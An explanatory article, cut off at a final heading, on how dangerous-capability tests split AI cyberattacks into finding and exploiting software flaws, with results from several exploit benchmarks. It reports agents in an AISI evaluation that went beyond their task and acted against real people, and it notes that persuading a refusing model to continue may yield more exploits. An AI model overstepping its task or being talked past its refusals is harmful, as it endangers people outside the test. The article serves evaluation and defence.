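# Discovery and execution as separate stages in tests of dangerous AI capabilities

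## Why evaluators test an attack in stages

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network, making a pathogen, or running a campaign that persuades people of a false belief. These tests measure ability rather than willingness, because a model that refuses to write attack code for the public may still be able to write it. Developers therefore often test a model before adding any safeguards, to see the most it can do, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

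The companies that build the models test them first. Governments do some testing too. Britain has its AI Security Institute (AISI), and in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Companies also let outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research test models before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders can often do little more than send the model prompts and read what comes back, and that they get days rather than weeks to test it. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic.

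Test results affect how a model is developed and released. In early August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety policy, in Astra, a model it was preparing. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach that level and so needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra two days later with those protections and restricted access to its strongest cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may flag harmless work by mistake and halt a long task partway, even one unrelated to security. An evaluation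 that overestimates a model's capabilities can therefore disrupt ordinary users' work, while one that underestimates them can put a dangerous tool in public hands.

Companies set capability thresholds, which define in advance the capabilities that should trigger extra safeguards. The Forum finds that its members' cyber thresholds mostly concern models that let a person with little training carry out a sophisticated attack, or that carry out a whole attack by themselves. Some thresholds cover both finding flaws and exploiting them. Amazon's describes a model that would enable a moderately skilled person both to discover valuable new flaws and to automate their exploitation. One of Meta's pairs automated discovery with reliable exploitation, before defenders can find and patch the flaw. OpenAI's includes both identifying flaws and developing working attacks on them. A company that knows only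 how well its model finds flaws has half of the evidence that such a threshold requires, and many of the available tests cover only one part of an attack.

### The attack chain

The habit of dividing an attack into ordered stages is older than any of these models, and it came into computer security from the military. American targeting doctrine has a "kill chain" of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. It is a chain because a failure at any one step interrupts the whole. Three analysts at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin borrowed the idea for network intrusions. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, divided an intrusion into seven stages, now known as the cyber kill chain:

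1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches possible targets and picks one.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packs an exploit and a remote-control program into something deliverable, such as a document.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, for instance by email.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, usually by way of a software flaw.
5. Installation: the attacker leaves a program behind in order to keep access.
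6. Command and control: the planted program makes contact, and the attacker can now steer it.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do, most often stealing data.

Hutchins and colleagues, writing for defenders, argued that an intruder has to get through every stage, so blocking any one of them stops the attack. They illustrated this with three attempts from one campaign. In the first, the attackers had a zero-day exploit, meaning an attack on a flaw for which no fix yet exists, but the attempt failed because the defenders blocked its delivery.

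None of the seven stages is specifically the search for an unknown flaw. Reconnaissance concerns the target, and weaponization starts with an existing exploit. This omission makes sense in a model that defenders built from the intrusions they saw, but AI evaluators care a great deal about finding flaws and have to include it somewhere. The Forum groups finding a flaw and using it into one area of testing, "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which is separate from reconnaissance.

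The other map in common use is MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the catalogue separates tactics, which are an attacker's immediate goals, from techniques, which are ways of reaching them. For example, obtaining passwords is a tactic, and copying them out of a machine's memory is a technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks as of October 2026, including new entries for attacks that use AI. Older texts list 14 tactics because they predate April, when MITRE split one in two. The tactics include getting into a network, gaining higher permissions, moving from machine to machine and stealing data. Unlike the phases of the kill chain, they have no fixed order, and an intrusion need not involve all of them.

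Two of the tactics in MITRE's list are called Discovery and Execution. Discovery is an intruder's attempt to learn about their surroundings, and Execution is the running of malicious code. Both are narrow steps, but the same words have much broader meanings in the testing of AI models.

AI companies use both maps for threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse a model and by what steps. As the Forum describes it, a company starts from a severe outcome, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and often draws on past disasters like the NotPetya malware. It writes out the chain of steps that leads to that outcome and states its assumptions about the attacker's skill and tools. Then it looks for the steps where an AI's help would be necessary, or at least a large advantage, and directs tests and safeguards at those. The hard step can be anywhere in the chain. At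 Google DeepMind, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) formalized the search for it in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*.

### A burglary in two parts

A burglary illustrates the two stages. Discovery is finding a usable opportunity for harm that nobody has pointed out, as when a burglar walking down a street notices that the back door of a house is unlocked. Execution is turning that opportunity into the harmful result. The burglar still has to get in without waking the dog, find the jewellery and leave without meeting the police.

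Suppose researchers want to know how dangerous this burglar is. They could pick a hundred streets, each with one unlocked door, and count how often the burglar finds it. They could also lead the burglar to an open door a hundred times and count how often the burglar steals the jewellery. Each test gives a stage score, which is the success rate on tasks that test one stage. Or they could run an end-to-end test, leaving the burglar at the end of the street without hints and checking later whether the jewellery is gone. To succeed, the burglar must complete every stage without help.

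Now put some numbers on it. The burglar spots the door on 80 streets out of 100 and, once at an open door, gets away with the jewellery 10 times out of 100. If the houses the burglar finds are about as hard to rob as the houses the researchers chose, the whole burglary succeeds on about 8 streets in 100:

0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08

Perfect eyesight would raise the burglar's overall chance of success only from 8 in 100 to 10 in 100, while doubling the success rate inside the house would raise it to 16 in 100. The stage inside the house is therefore the bottleneck, the stage where improvement would most raise the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

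An AI model often acts as an accomplice, and the relevant measure is then uplift, which is the improvement in a person's results with the model compared with the same person's results without it. An accomplice who is good at spotting unlocked doors would help this burglar rob at most two more houses in a hundred. The same accomplice could help a burglar who moves silently but is bad at noticing unlocked doors rob dozens more. Uplift therefore depends on the user as well as the model, which is why several of the Forum's members specify the user's skill level in their thresholds.

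### The case for splitting

Only the completed burglary does any harm, so it may seem odd to test anything less. The reasons are mostly practical.

Small tests take little work to run. A typical one is the capture-the-flag exercise, a puzzle in an isolated environment where the model has to break something to reach a hidden piece of text, the "flag". A program can check the answer, so evaluators can run the same puzzle many times on many models. A cyber range, which is a simulated network for multi-step attacks, takes far more work to build. Trials that compare people working with and without a model require evaluators to recruit participants. For an outside tester with less than a week, a set of small tasks may be the only realistic choice.

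Single-stage tasks are also easier to grade because each has a yes-or-no result. It isn't obvious how much credit a model deserves for getting halfway through an attack. *RangeFactory* (2026), a collection of 1,148 simulated multi-step attacks, addresses this by measuring both the share of runs that reach the final objective and how far along the chain the average run gets.

Safety has become a more pressing reason. In 2026 AISI gave AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) internet access during a cyber evaluation, since a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and added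 live monitoring, and was able to resume most of the work by October. The internet access that made the simulated attack realistic also made it dangerous. A model that only has to find a flaw in a program on a sealed machine has access to much less.

Testing in stages also helps show where an attack failed. An end-to-end score of zero doesn't show whether the model failed at the first step or the last, and a higher score doesn't show where the unsuccessful runs stopped. In *RangeFactory*'s main comparison, the best model, Kimi-K3, completed 55.7% of its attacks, and 75.5% of the runs that reached the first objective went on to finish. These figures imply that about 26 runs in every 100 failed before the first objective and another 18 or so failed later. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of AI systems that carry out authorised break-ins, likewise concludes that stage tests are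 better for pinpointing bottlenecks, while end-to-end tests are better for judging how well a system plans and carries out a whole attack.

The same analysis describes the drawbacks of splitting an attack into stages. Somebody has to set up an idealised starting point for each stage test by hand, and the test loses information that would have passed from one stage to the next. If researchers lead a burglar to an open door, for example, the burglar skips an evening of watching the house and might have learned during it where the dog sleeps.

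The last reason is early warning. A model that can't yet complete an attack may already manage some of its parts, so stage scores can rise while end-to-end scores remain at zero. Companies want this warning because safeguards take time to build, and some set graded thresholds so that the first precautions begin well before the risk becomes intolerable. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra was a broadly similar warning, regardless of which tests led to it. The company acted on a capability it could not rule out, weeks before it was ready to confirm it.

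### From one score to the other

An early score is useful as a warning only if it is related to the later one. The Forum advises companies not to base a decision on any single evaluation. It suggests using a range of evidence that includes attack planning, finding new zero-day exploits, writing complex malware, gaining further access inside a system, and a complete autonomous attack on a well-defended target. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), how far capability assessments can support decisions about risk at all is still an unsolved question.

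The main question about discovery and execution is whether a high discovery score means the model will also succeed at execution, and whether a low score rules that out.

A model that can find flaws in software may also be able to exploit them, since finding a flaw takes some understanding of how a program works, and that understanding should help in exploiting it. But a model could be good at finding flaws and still be bad at exploiting them. A company that mistakes such a model for a complete attacker will restrict a tool that defenders could have used to find and repair the same flaws.

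A model that scores low on discovery may still be able to carry out an attack if someone gives it a flaw to exploit. Attackers can get these flaws from public reports, which often appear before every user has installed the fix.

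## Where discovery ends and execution begins

Discovery ends and execution begins once the model has found a usable opportunity. In a cyberattack, that opportunity is usually a software flaw, and the harmful result might be control of a computer, stolen data or a service that stops working.

The information given to a model at the start determines which stage a test measures. Cybersecurity benchmarks differ most in what they provide at the start, according to *ReproBench* (2026), a test of whether models can reproduce known flaws from scratch. Some provide source code, while others provide a description of the flaw, details of the patch that fixed it, or a running copy of the program. If the description of the flaw is precise enough, the model has nothing left to discover. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of finding and repairing flaws, agents get only the code and a description of the system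 and its threats, because with a hint about the location they would just be repairing a known flaw.

### Recognising, finding and prioritising

Even when the tester gives no hints, people use "discovery" for three different abilities. The first is recognising a flaw in a passage of code that someone has already selected. The second is finding a flaw in a whole codebase, where nearly every passage is fine. The third is prioritising, which means judging which flaws are worth attacking.

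A dispute in April 2026 concerned these differences. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations because of its skill at computer attacks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described how Anthropic's staff had used the model to search for flaws. They gave it a whole project and, in effect, asked it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and separate copies of it then worked down the list. A final copy checked whether each reported bug was "real and interesting". The highlighted results included a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, both operating systems. The OpenBSD flaw came from a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total. The run that found it cost less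 than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The security company AISLE, which has its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws, responded within two days. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, extracted the flawed functions and gave them to small, cheap models, most of them open. All eight models flagged the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. On the OpenBSD flaw, one model of eight reconstructed the whole problem and another classified the code as secure. Fort concluded that "discovery-grade AI cybersecurity capabilities are broadly accessible with current models".

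Fort had tested recognition. Fort acknowledged that the models received the right function, often with hints, and that their results were an upper bound on what they would achieve in a full search. The recognition result was also questionable, because when a reader gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. All six flagged the flawed code every time, but only one cleared the repaired code every time, and three never cleared it.

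Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, found the same problem on a much larger scale. They showed models pairs of functions, one flawed and one repaired, and credited a model only if it flagged the first and cleared the second. Many published tests instead score each function separately using F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines how many of the flaws a model flags with how many of its flags are correct. Imagine a model that pays no attention to the code and flags any function with probability p. It gets both verdicts in a pair right with probability p(1 − p), and gets both of them backwards equally often. Its F1, when half the functions are flawed, is

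F1 = 2p / (1 + 2p)

which rises with every extra flag and reaches 0.67 when the model flags everything. On the study's largest set of pairs, GPT-5.2 flagged both versions 82% of the time and got 11% of pairs right, for an F1 of 0.672. Grok 4.3 got 25% of pairs right, more than twice as many, and its F1 was slightly lower. Over 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 closely followed how often a model flagged both versions (a rank correlation of 0.86) and had little to do with how often it got the pair right (0.16).

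For 37 of the 68 models in the study, pairs judged correctly did not outnumber pairs judged backwards by a statistically clear margin. The models' internal activity may contain more information than their verdicts show. A simple classifier that Cichoń and Dmitruk trained on that activity could tell the flawed version from its repair in about 78% of pairs of similar length. None of the models is among the strongest of late 2026, but the problem with the score applies to any model. If eight out of eight models flag a flawed function, the result means little until the same eight are also tested on a sound one.

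Finding a flaw is harder than recognising one, as the security company Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) showed with the same two flaws. Semgrep gave five models either the whole file or just the flawed function, eight times each. With the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 made the real flaw its main finding in 2 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none, although Opus mentioned the right function in 7. With the function alone, both models identified the flaw and part of how it worked in all 8 runs. Semgrep's summary, that no model found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints", is harsher than these results justify. But both models did much worse with the whole file, which is itself only a small part of an operating system.

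David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, also gave models the right file, for six flaws that Anthropic had credited to Mythos or had probably found with it. Three models made 54 attempts in total and found the intended flaw in 6, and GPT-5.5 made five of those 6. The models usually failed because they settled too early on other suspicious code in the same file. The study probably understates what Anthropic's public models could do at the time, because the model it lists as Claude Opus 4.7 has the identifier of Opus 4, which is a year older. When a model has to search a whole repository, it can also fail by never opening the right function. The agents that *Antaeus* (2026) used for comparison inspected only the functions they considered promising, and stopped before reaching the flawed ones.

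In *System Over Model*, Fort responded to the complaint about isolated functions by running a cheap model, GPT-5.4-nano, over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, one file at a time. On the file with the famous flaw, the scanner caught it in 2 of 3 runs. The full scan left hundreds of findings even after the model filtered its own results, so Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 that ranked highest. Several were real bugs, and FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed some of them. All of this, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100.

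A cheap model can find flaws if someone sorts through its output, which is a separate task. In clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher reran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models. One model's run ended with 30 findings, of which only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the famous flaw. The same model did find the famous flaw in all 17 further scans of the file. When the model then checked whether an attacker could reach each reported flaw, the 30 findings fell to 5. The researcher also ran this check on the famous flaw in five trials, and the model kept it each time.

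Mythos Preview seems much better at this kind of sorting. Carlini and colleagues found that human experts agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. But a severe flaw may be useless to a particular attacker. For example, Mythos found one in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not build a working attack using it.

AISLE provides good evidence on recognition, at least for the easier flaw, and fairly good evidence on finding that flaw with a scanner and a patient reviewer. Fort reports no rediscovery of the OpenBSD flaw in the follow-up. Neither article tests execution, because Fort asked the models how an attack might go but didn't have them build one. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about execution, because Mythos could turn flaws into complete attacks.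 That worry would remain even if small models matched Mythos at finding flaws.

### Where a trigger belongs

A trigger is an input that exposes a flaw, usually by crashing the program, without giving the attacker control. Evaluators disagree about which stage it completes. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counts crashing a program as part of exploit development. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) treats a crash as evidence of discovery. The agent reports each bug with an input that crashes Windows and an analysis of the cause. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also scores a crash as recovering the flaw. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) complain that existing benchmarks "treat a crash as exploitation success".

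The choice of where execution begins can reverse the conclusion about a model. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and grades the worst crash on five tiers, from a basic crash to full control of the program. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 produced well over a hundred crashes on the lowest tiers and never got past the third, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten targets. Opus 4.6 therefore succeeded at execution more than a hundred times if a crash counts, but never if execution requires full control.

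For most attacks, the trigger fits better under discovery, because it proves that the flaw is real but doesn't let an attacker steal anything. Attacks meant to crash machines are the exception. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash machines repeatedly over a network, so someone who wants to take a company offline is nearly finished once the trigger works.

Some tests measure neither stage in full. In CyberGym, a set of 1,507 past vulnerabilities, the model is given a description of a flaw and must cause a crash. A model that succeeds has not discovered the flaw, since it was told what to look for, and causing the crash does not give it control of anything.

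### Multiplying the stages

For an attack on software, the burglary calculation becomes:

P(whole chain) = P(find) × P(execute, given found)

Take an invented model and 100 programs with one flaw each. The model finds 80 of the flaws and exploits 20 of those 80, so its conditional success at execution is 25%:

0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2

This equation is true by definition, even if the two stages are not independent. The second term is hard to measure because it covers only the flaws that the model being tested finds. An execution test usually gives every model the same flaws, which makes the comparison fair but includes flaws that a given model would have missed.

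Suppose the tester supplies all 100 flaws, and the model again exploits 20 of the 80 it would have found alone. Working alone, it would find and exploit 20 of the 100, so its true success rate is 0.2. If the other 20 flaws are hard to exploit as well as hard to find, the model might fail on all of them and score 20% on execution. Multiplying the discovery and execution scores then gives 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16, which is too low. If those 20 are easy to exploit once someone points them out, the model might exploit 16 of them and score 36%. The product is then 0.8 × 0.36 ≈ 0.29, which is too high.

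*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which one hidden factor makes both stages succeed or both fail. If that factor is favourable half the time, each stage scores 50% when tested alone. Multiplying the scores gives 25%, but the attack succeeds 50% of the time. The paper's guarantees about risk assume that a model does no better from situations it reaches by itself than from those testers prepared. The paper calls this the transport assumption and notes that the stage tests do not check it.

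For *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a two-part attack system on an older OpenAI coding model and tested it on 72 known flaws in AI-agent software. They measured how often the system found the flaw, how often it exploited a flaw they described to it, and how often it did both. An attacker reaches direct flaws through the software's own interface and indirect flaws through outside material, such as a document that the software reads later.

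| Flaws | Found | Exploited when supplied | Product of the two | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (59) | 74.6% | 91.5% | 68.3% | 59.3% |
| Indirect (13) | 59.0% | 71.8% | 42.4% | 59.0% |
| All (72) | 71.8% | 88.0% | 63.2% | 59.3% |

The product is nine points too high for direct flaws and almost seventeen too low for indirect ones. These errors partly cancel, so the product for all 72 flaws is only four points off.

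In the first complete run, the system exploited all 8 indirect flaws it found, so the ones it missed were probably harder to exploit as well. It exploited 35 of the 44 direct flaws it found, or 80%, compared with 91.5% when Liang and colleagues supplied the flaw. Differences between the flaws can't explain this whole gap, because even if every direct flaw the system missed was exploitable once supplied, about 39 of the 44 it found must have been exploitable too. Liang and colleagues' descriptions were probably more useful to the system than its own notes, though with so few flaws, some of the gap may be due to chance.

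### The objection that the stages overlap

The equation treats an attack as one search followed by one exploit. Attackers go back and forth between the two, so one might doubt that the stages are separate abilities.

Building an exploit helps check a finding. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits, which show that a suspected flaw is real. Semgrep cautions that keeping only the findings a model can exploit means discarding real flaws that it could not. Failed execution can also redirect the search, as when an agent in CyberBinGym judged a bug too weak to use and looked for another. Some attacks need several flaws, so discovery has to continue after the first is found. Mythos wrote one browser exploit that combined four.

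If this is right, better execution also improves discovery, so the burglary calculations, which changed one rate and held the other fixed, understate the value of better execution. An attacker whose exploit fails also still knows about the flaw and can try again. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how much this matters for a four-step attack in which the agent has failed ten tests of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the risk of a completed attack is at most 1% over 169 attempts at single steps, with 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps its progress, the same tests support that limit for only 10 attempts.

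Discovery and execution can fail separately even when they overlap, and scoring them separately shows which one failed. Liang and colleagues classified each of the 29 failed attacks in their first run by the earliest stage that blocked it. In 20 cases the system never reported the flaw, and in 9 it reported the flaw but could not exploit it. Better exploit-writing would have made at most those 9 attacks succeed, unless it also improved the search for flaws.

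This kind of accounting requires a list of known flaws. Liang and colleagues could count the missed flaws because they had chosen all 72 in advance. The system received no credit for eight other vulnerabilities it found. When a model searches new code, evaluators can count its failed exploits but not the flaws it overlooked.

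## From a known software flaw to a working exploit

In 2026, several groups published tests built from known software flaws. In most of them, models reached the flaw far more often than they built a working exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw to gain something of value, such as control of a machine or secret data. This gap has shrunk quickly. Part of it was never due to the models, because some of the flaws in these tests are impossible to exploit.

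### Recovered but not exploited

CyberBinGym simulates what an attacker can do after a software maker releases a fix. Many users take months to install it, and during that time an attacker can compare the old program with the new one to work out what was wrong. Wijayadi and colleagues assembled 100 such pairs from 53 open-source projects. The agent gets both versions in compiled form, with no source code and no description of the flaw. To recover the flaw, it must supply a trigger that makes the old version fail but not the new one. To exploit the flaw, it must obtain a secret from a server running the old version, and people then read the run to check that the agent didn't take a shortcut. The two outcomes are scored separately, and the agents ran with the developers' safeguards off.

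| Model | Flaw recovered | Flaw exploited | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% | $28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% | $15 |
| Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% | $38 |

GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have almost the same recovery scores, but GPT-5.6 exploited more than three times as many programs. Recovery scores alone therefore don't show how much the two models differ in their ability to exploit software flaws.

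Recovery here is discovery with a large hint, since the fixed version narrows the search. When Wijayadi and colleagues withheld the fixed version on 20 tasks, GPT-5.6's recovery rate fell from 90% to 55%, and its exploitation rate fell from 25% to 10%.

The unexploited flaws may have been useless to an attacker. To check, Wijayadi and colleagues looked at the 22 tasks that at least one of the three agents had exploited. Claude got as far as a crash and no further on 13 of them, and Kimi on 17, so those were real failures of execution. GPT-5.6 stopped at a crash on only 2, but that is weak evidence because its own 20 successes are part of the set, so it could not have failed on more than 2. The check also doesn't show whether anyone could exploit the flaws in the other 78 tasks.

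Giving the models a written description of the flaw didn't help much either. Wijayadi and colleagues compared runs with and without one on 50 tasks. GPT-5.6 exploited the flaw in 24% of tasks without the description and 20% with it, while Kimi produced one exploit with the description and none without. Not knowing what the flaw was therefore mostly wasn't what held these models back at the second stage.

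GPT-5.6 did better when it could attempt each task more than once. With one attempt at each of 20 tasks, it recovered 68.3% of the flaws and exploited 11.7%. With three attempts, it recovered 90.0% and exploited 25.0%. An attacker can usually try again, so a score from single attempts understates the danger.

Wijayadi and colleagues also rated each task by how hard the program was to analyse and the flaw to trigger. GPT-5.6 recovered fewer flaws at the hardest level (85%) than at the easiest (95%). But it exploited 27.5% of the hardest tasks (11 of 40), compared with 15% of the easiest (3 of 20), and Claude's exploitation rate rose from 0% to 10%. This may be because larger programs give an attacker more ways to build an exploit once the flaw is triggered. The numbers are small, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Still, if a single kind of difficulty governed both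 stages, both rates should have fallen.

The exploitation rate also varied by type of flaw. GPT-5.6 recovered all 10 flaws in one family of memory errors and exploited 1 of them. In another family, it exploited 8 of 15.

### Where attempts stall

A pass-or-fail score gives no credit for a near miss. Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench, published in May 2026, to show how far each attempt gets. It uses 41 past flaws in V8, the engine that runs the JavaScript code of web pages in Chrome and several other browsers. The model receives a short description of the flaw and the code change that fixed it, so there is little left to discover. Automatic checks then place its best result on a ladder of five tiers, from Tier 5 at the bottom to Tier 1 at the top:

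- Tier 5: the model gets the engine to run the faulty code.
- Tier 4: the model triggers the flaw, so that the old engine misbehaves and the repaired one doesn't.
- Tier 3: the model gains some control over data inside the engine's sandbox, a walled-off area of memory that is supposed to contain any damage.
- Tier 2: the model gains some access to memory outside the sandbox.
- Tier 1: the model takes control of what the program does next. The top achievement in this tier is full code execution, which means running any code the attacker likes.

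Each model had three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt. A turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. The counts below show on how many of the 41 flaws each model reached a given point in at least one attempt.

| Model | Triggered | Control inside the sandbox | Access outside it | Full code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
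| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models and one restricted model, Mythos Preview. Four of the public models rarely or never got further than triggering a flaw. The other four often gained some control inside the sandbox but almost always got stuck there. GPT-5.5 reached full code execution on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool instead of the standard setup. Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 18 of the 37 flaws it triggered (49%), while GPT-5.5 did so on none of the 27 it triggered in the same setup.

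The summary slightly overstates the results when it says that public models trigger flaws "routinely", since the best of them triggered 27 of 41 and the weakest triggered 5. But the main result is clear enough. In May, a model could score well on triggering these flaws and still have no ability to take over the engine.

Lee and Brumley think the public models stalled because of limits in their reasoning, not because they had too few turns. Failed attempts ended at many different points rather than clustering at the 300-turn limit, and Mythos Preview succeeded under the same limit.

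### Four months later

In May, a company could have used these results to argue that its public model could not take over a well-defended browser engine, but that argument would have been out of date by the end of the summer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports 410 runs of ExploitBench for each model. Opus 4.8, the previous model in the line, produced 2 full exploits and Opus 5 produced 99, although Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports 222 for the company's strongest model. Days later, less than four months after the benchmark appeared, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 100% for Astra, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model for cyber work. A perfect score requires full code execution on all 41 flaws.

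A failed execution test is a poor reason to rule execution out for long. It shows what one model could do with the tools and budget used in the test. The jump from 2 exploits to 99 took one new version and no special training, so a company can't assume that the next model will fail too. It has to run the test again or leave a wide safety margin.

Expert judgement doesn't predict exploitation very well either. Lee had once discussed a plan for exploiting one of the 41 flaws with the person who wrote an earlier exploit for it, and they had dismissed the plan as too complex. Cheng and colleagues recount that Mythos Preview carried it out. Scores on the middle tier were a better guide. In May, GPT-5.5 already had some control inside the sandbox on 13 flaws, and an evaluator who watched that tier would have had less reason to be surprised in September. This is only one case, but stage scores are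 meant to give this kind of early warning.

Astra's 100% score needs careful interpretation because the 41 flaws are public, and a model's training data may have included published accounts of how to exploit some of them. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this test and Sol scored 5.5%.

Memory is not the only possible reason for the drop from 100% to 39%. Epoch AI says experts know or strongly suspect that the original 41 flaws permit full code execution, while OpenAI warns that some of the newer 20 may not. The newer test also requires attacks on official releases of Chrome. OpenAI attributes Sol's 5.5% partly to the 300-turn cap and reports 11.5% with looser limits, which seems to conflict with Lee and Brumley's view that turns were not what held models back. Whatever caused the drop, a 39% success rate on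 new flaws in a browser engine is too high to rule out that a model can complete the execution stage. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

Models have also come close to the maximum score on an easier test. Anthropic gives a model a set of crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 found in the Firefox browser and asks for a working exploit, with the browser's own sandbox and some other protections removed. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 22 of 250 runs, Opus 5 in 131, Mythos 5 in 221 and Mythos 5.1 in 245.

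### Flaws that nobody can exploit

A score of 20% on an exploitation test may be better than it sounds, because even a perfect attacker might not be able to exploit every flaw in the test. Usually nobody knows how many are exploitable.

The problem is clearest in the largest of these tests. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 past flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. With standard protections off, it then has two hours to run code that the system should not allow it to run. To count as a success, the exploit must also use the intended flaw, which a second model checks. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17%), GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%) and GPT-5.4 on 54. None of the other four models succeeded on more than 15.

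Wang and colleagues have no proven exploit for every flaw, and they acknowledge that some failures may come from flaws that can't be exploited. In private correspondence with Epoch AI, they estimated that 60–70% of the flaws permit code execution in the default setting. Epoch AI took the midpoint, about 584 flaws, as the real maximum:

157 / 584 ≈ 27%

The same correction raises later scores by half again:

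| Model | Reported score | Share of exploitable flaws, if 65% are |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | 61% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 47% |
| Mythos 5 | 28.4% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 34% |

On this estimate, which is only an informed guess, Astra exploits about two thirds of the flaws that anyone could. Wang and colleagues can prove only that at least 27% of the flaws are exploitable, because they recorded exploits for 239 of them across all their models and some longer runs.

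Small differences in the table don't mean much, because test conditions have changed since May. Anthropic now uses a version with 869 flaws, and OpenAI ran Astra and Sol without a time limit. GPT-5.5 scored 13% in the original study and 25.95% in figures that Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported in June.

The time limit is one reason the setup can matter this much. In a longer trial of six hours per flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still exploiting more flaws well past the second hour. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited fewer flaws than its predecessor, 7 against 15, and Wang and colleagues found that it often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was unusable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the tasks on safety grounds even with the outer filters off. A low execution score can therefore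 result from early stopping or refusals, and someone who persuades the model to continue may get more exploits from it.

Counting only exploits that use the intended flaw also lowers scores. When any route to the secret counts, Mythos Preview succeeded on 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 210. Mythos Preview used a different flaw in 69 of those tasks and GPT-5.5 in 90, often a stronger one that the model found nearby. The rule makes the comparison fair because every model faces the same problem. But an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, and without the rule GPT-5.5 looks almost as capable as Mythos Preview.

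### With the protections on

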